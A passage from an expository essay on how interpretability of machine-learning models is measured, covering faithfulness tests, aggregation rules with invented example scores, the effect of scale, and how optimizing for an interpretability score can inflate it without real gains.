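The faithfulness tests are also questionable. In one, a larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the tested model gains points if it then changes its answer. A model that follows whatever text it is given would score well. Meditron scored well on the test with missing words because it tended to answer "unknown" anyway, as Shailya and colleagues acknowledge.

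Different tests of faithfulness can rank the same models in very different ways. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, compared six versions of the language model Gemma 2 with three tests:

- The first inserts a word into the question. If this changes the answer, the explanation should mention the word.
- The second checks whether the same input words matter for the answer and for the explanation.
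- The third, which Yeo and colleagues introduce, checks whether the same internal activations matter for both.

On a set of commonsense questions, the largest chat model ranked first on the first faithfulness test (59), last on the second (15), and second on the third (37). Yeo and colleagues argue that the second test is unreliable because it gives the model unfamiliar inputs. They also found that chat models tended to give more plausible and more faithful explanations than their versions without chat training. This is some evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are correlated, but it depends on which faithfulness test one trusts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, for much the same reason.

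The evidence is clearer for simpler models. *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms* (Margot and Luta, 2020) scores models made of if-then rules on accuracy, simplicity and stability, which is how many rules stay the same when the model learns from a different sample. When the models predicted numbers, the correlation was −0.27 between accuracy and simplicity and −0.10 for each of the other two pairs. When they predicted categories, all three correlations were close to zero. The three scores therefore don't reflect a single property.

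People's ratings can have the opposite problem. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people rated explanations of why a program flagged a review as fake. They rated six qualities that earlier research treats as distinct, but many of the ratings overlapped too much to pass standard tests of discriminant validity. People may have formed one general impression of an explanation and used it to answer every question. Adding up the six ratings would then mostly count that impression six times.

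Criteria can form a joint measure even if they correlate weakly. Socioeconomic status combines income, education and occupation, even though an artist can be highly educated and poor. Such a measure is formative, in Lalor and Guo's sense, because its parts make up the construct instead of resulting from it. This seems the best defence of combining the criteria. But a formative measure needs a reason for including each part, and ideally evidence that it predicts something, as socioeconomic status predicts health. Neither Shailya and colleagues nor Margot and Luta tested whether people can predict or correct high-scoring models more easily.

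Other writers doubt that there is one construct to measure. Lipton calls interpretability "not a monolithic concept", and *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) criticizes papers for using the word in many senses, often without defining it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) illustrates the difference by contrasting computer scientists, who usually want to understand the model itself, with a biologist, who may want to know what its outputs reveal about cells. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, proposes separating kinds of interpretability by which part of a machine learning system one wants to explain and which part one uses to explain it. On this view, it makes little sense to ask how interpretable a model is overall, but people can still rank models for their own purposes.

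### Aggregation rules

Suppose someone accepts all three criteria and has valid scores for each, from 0 to 1. These scores are invented:

| | Agreement | Faithfulness | Concepts | Mean | Minimum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Model C | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

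The mean ranks the models A, C, B, the minimum ranks them B, A, C, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the product of the three scores) ranks them A, B, C. No model is at least as good as another on every criterion and better on at least one, so the scores alone are no reason to prefer any of these orders.

The rules differ in how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With the mean, A's high agreement compensates fully for its low faithfulness. With the geometric mean it compensates partly, and with the minimum it doesn't compensate at all. The mean is the wrong rule for someone who thinks an unfaithful explanation is worthless however convincing it looks.

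Any of the three models can come first, depending on how the criteria are weighted. Equal weights put A first. If faithfulness counts for 60% and agreement and concepts for 20% each, C comes first with 0.77, ahead of B with 0.66 and A with 0.58. B comes first only if concepts count for almost nothing. For example, with weights of 47% for agreement, 53% for faithfulness and 0% for concepts, B beats C by 0.653 to 0.645.

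Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. Shailya and colleagues combine plausibility P and faithfulness F with

T = (P + F)/2 − (P − F)² / (2(P + F))

The first part is the mean, and the second is a penalty for a gap between the two scores. The formula simplifies to the harmonic mean, 2PF/(P + F), which treats plausibility (P) and faithfulness (F) alike. But on the pain questions, plausibility ranged only from 0.66 to 0.79, while faithfulness ranged from 0.19 to 0.58. Plausibility varied less partly because half of it is consistency, which was above 0.96 for every model. The total therefore ranks the models as faithfulness alone does, except that Gemma and BioMistral swap places on the pain questions, where their totals are 0.3616 and 0.3613. The top model also depends on the questions, with Llama 3 first on pain treatment and Gemma first on medical research.

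**Units.** To combine unlike quantities, such as a correlation and a number of rules, researchers have to put them on one scale. Margot and Luta score a model's simplicity by dividing the total length of the shortest model's rules by the total length of the model's own rules. If one model's rules have a total length of 10 and another's 20, their simplicity scores are 1.0 and 0.5. If their accuracy and stability scores add up to 1.0 and 1.3, the first model beats the second by 2.0 to 1.8. When a third model with a length of 2 is added, the first two models' simplicity scores fall to 0.2 and 0.1, and the second beats the first by 1.4 to 1.2, although neither has changed. Margot and Luta acknowledge that their score makes sense only within the set of models compared. They also note that 100 rules with one condition each get the same simplicity score as one rule with 100 conditions.

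*SR4-Fit* (2026) extends Margot and Luta's score and uses it only for models made of rules, because other models have no rules to count. This restriction avoids some arbitrary conversions, but it means the score can't be used to compare a rule list with a neural network.

A hospital could require a minimum score on every criterion before it compares mean scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, only B qualifies. With a cut-off of 0.4, A qualifies too and has the higher mean. A cut-off makes sense when there is a reason for the exact number, for example if studies showed that doctors stop noticing errors below it. Otherwise the number is arbitrary, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't show that.

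**Choice of formula.** *Unifying VXAI* (2025) found more than 400 measures of explanation quality in 362 sources and grouped them into 41 types. If each of the three criteria had ten reasonable formulas, there would be 1,000 joint measures even before weights were chosen. Simple tests can rule out some formulas. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested 18 measures of how well a label fits a unit, checking whether each gives a worse score when the label covers too few inputs and when it covers too many. Only five passed both tests, including IoU and F1.

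All three scores should also describe the same explanation. For the film-review classifier, attention did better on agreement and LIME on faithfulness, so taking the better score for each criterion would give the classifier a combination of scores that neither explanation achieved. Faithfulness doesn't always determine which explanation to score. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that many incompatible explanations of one network can pass strict causal tests. If one of them uses familiar concepts and another doesn't, the network has no single concept score until someone decides which explanation to use.

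The alternative to a total is a profile, which reports each score separately. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) supports this approach, arguing that different situations call for different properties. An auditor looking for hidden biases might choose C for its faithfulness, while a designer who wants a model to rely on the same things as people might choose A. Comparing profiles can still rule out any model that another model dominates. *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS* (Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs, 2021) keeps all the remaining models, known as the Pareto front, and lets users choose among them.

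A profile doesn't identify a best model when no model dominates. Choosing A over C requires deciding how much faithfulness to give up for agreement, and a total score makes that decision less visible. Jacobs and Wallach make a similar point about fairness, where disputes about formulas are often disputes about values. A good profile would also include the uncertainty in each score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends repeating an analysis with several random seeds and reporting which findings stay the same and which don't.

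### What the measures say about scale

Researchers have used several of these measures to ask whether larger models are easier to understand, and they have reached different answers:

| Measure | Finding | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| How well people predict units | No clear gain with scale | Existing vision networks that differ in many ways |
| Circuit size | Smaller circuits in wider models with equally many nonzero weights | Sparse language models trained for the comparison |
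| Metrics for named and unnamed concepts | Better with more compute | Language models with the same concept layer |
| Scores for descriptions of features | Higher in larger models, including random ones | Language models with larger autoencoders for larger models |

Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the models. Gao et al. and Madsen et al. designed their networks to be interpretable, and extra size may make such networks more interpretable without doing the same for ordinary ones. "Scale" also means different things across studies. Gao et al. made networks wider without adding nonzero weights, which companies don't usually do when they train larger models.

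But the measures could disagree even about the same two networks. Suppose someone doubles the number of units in a network from 1,000 to 2,000. People can predict 80% of the units in both versions, while the circuit for closing a string shrinks from 40 edges to 20. The average unit is as predictable as before and the task is easier to trace, but the number of units nobody can predict has doubled from 200 to 400. All three results are correct and consistent, but averaging them would be a mistake because they don't measure the same property.

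A fairer test of convergent validity would apply every measure to the same set of models. The closest example involves weight-sparse models, which generally did better than dense ones on both circuit size and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights. These two measures support each other, but both favour networks with few connections, so their agreement is less surprising than agreement between, for example, circuit size and people's success at predicting outputs would be.

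The choice of units can exaggerate the result. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call zero weights trivially interpretable because they contribute nothing. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero and 15% of those pass a test, then 99.915% of all the weights are interpretable in this sense. That figure would fall only to 99.9% if every nonzero weight failed. They report the share of nonzero weights that pass, which is much more informative.

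### Training a model to score well

Once researchers have a score for interpretability, they can train or select models to raise it. Carmichael and colleagues tried this in 2021 with a score called introspectability. For each class of picture, they average a network's activations over many examples. The score is the average cosine distance, or 1 minus cosine similarity, across all pairs of classes. If the average activations are (1, 0) for ships and (0.6, 0.8) for horses, the cosine similarity is 0.6 and the introspectability is 0.4. The idea is that a network is easier to understand if it represents different classes in clearly different ways.

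An evolutionary program then searched among 15,625 possible designs, combining and altering the networks that scored best on accuracy and introspectability in each generation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the highest introspectability was 0.33 when the program searched for accuracy alone, 0.55 when it searched for both, and 0.65 when training also rewarded introspectability. The highest accuracy was about 88% in all three cases, but the most accurate networks weren't the most introspectable. Median accuracy fell from 84% to about 74% when the search included introspectability.

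Some networks had high introspectability but predicted no better than guessing. That alone doesn't make the score invalid, since a useless model can be easy to understand. But the formula doesn't require that people can name what separates the classes, and two classes can differ greatly along directions that mean nothing to anyone. The score also has no obvious connection with agreement, faithfulness or the concept count.

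Carmichael and colleagues also admit that someone could cheat by adding useless layers at the end of the network. In the example with ships and horses, suppose two extra units copy the network's prediction, giving (10, 0) for ships and (0, 10) for horses, and the network ignores both units. The full lists of activations become (1, 0, 10, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0, 10). Their cosine similarity is 0.6/101, or about 0.006, so introspectability rises from 0.4 to 0.994. Yet the network classifies pictures exactly as before and is slightly harder to understand because it has more parts.

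Ordinary training can unintentionally produce a milder version of this effect. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models learn from human writing to produce human-sounding answers, so their explanations become plausible whether or not they are faithful. A joint measure would then rise with agreement alone, unless its formula kept high agreement from offsetting low faithfulness.

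A model can be trained directly to produce explanations that agree with human highlights. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) trained text classifiers this way and varied the weight given to the highlights. With one exception, no version was best at both classification and plausibility. The paper says the aim is to change the model's decisions, not just its explanations, but a better plausibility score alone doesn't show which has changed.

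A more promising approach is to build a requirement into the model's design. *The Standard Interpretable Model* compared an ordinary network with one trained to meet a requirement and one whose layers enforce it. One requirement was that the network should rank examples as people do. Average error doesn't measure this well. If people score two pictures 0.50 and 0.55 for how snowy they are, a network that outputs 0.54 and 0.51 has an average error of 0.04 but gets the order wrong. A network that outputs 0.30 and 0.35 has an average error of 0.20 but gets the order right. But building in a requirement guarantees only that requirement, and the paper also found that enforcing a requirement locally doesn't make the whole model interpretable.

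Whichever approach researchers take, they need to test the result with something that training didn't target. Fel and colleagues did this when they tested their harmonized transformer on partly hidden animals. Carmichael and colleagues gave a fifth of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong labels and looked for them with a method that compares each picture's activations with the average for its class. When they checked the most suspicious fifth of the pictures, they found about 20% more of the wrong labels with a high-introspectability network than with a low-introspectability one. This is useful, but the method relies on the same distances between classes that the search had increased. Nobody tested whether people could predict the selected networks' outputs or explain their mistakes.
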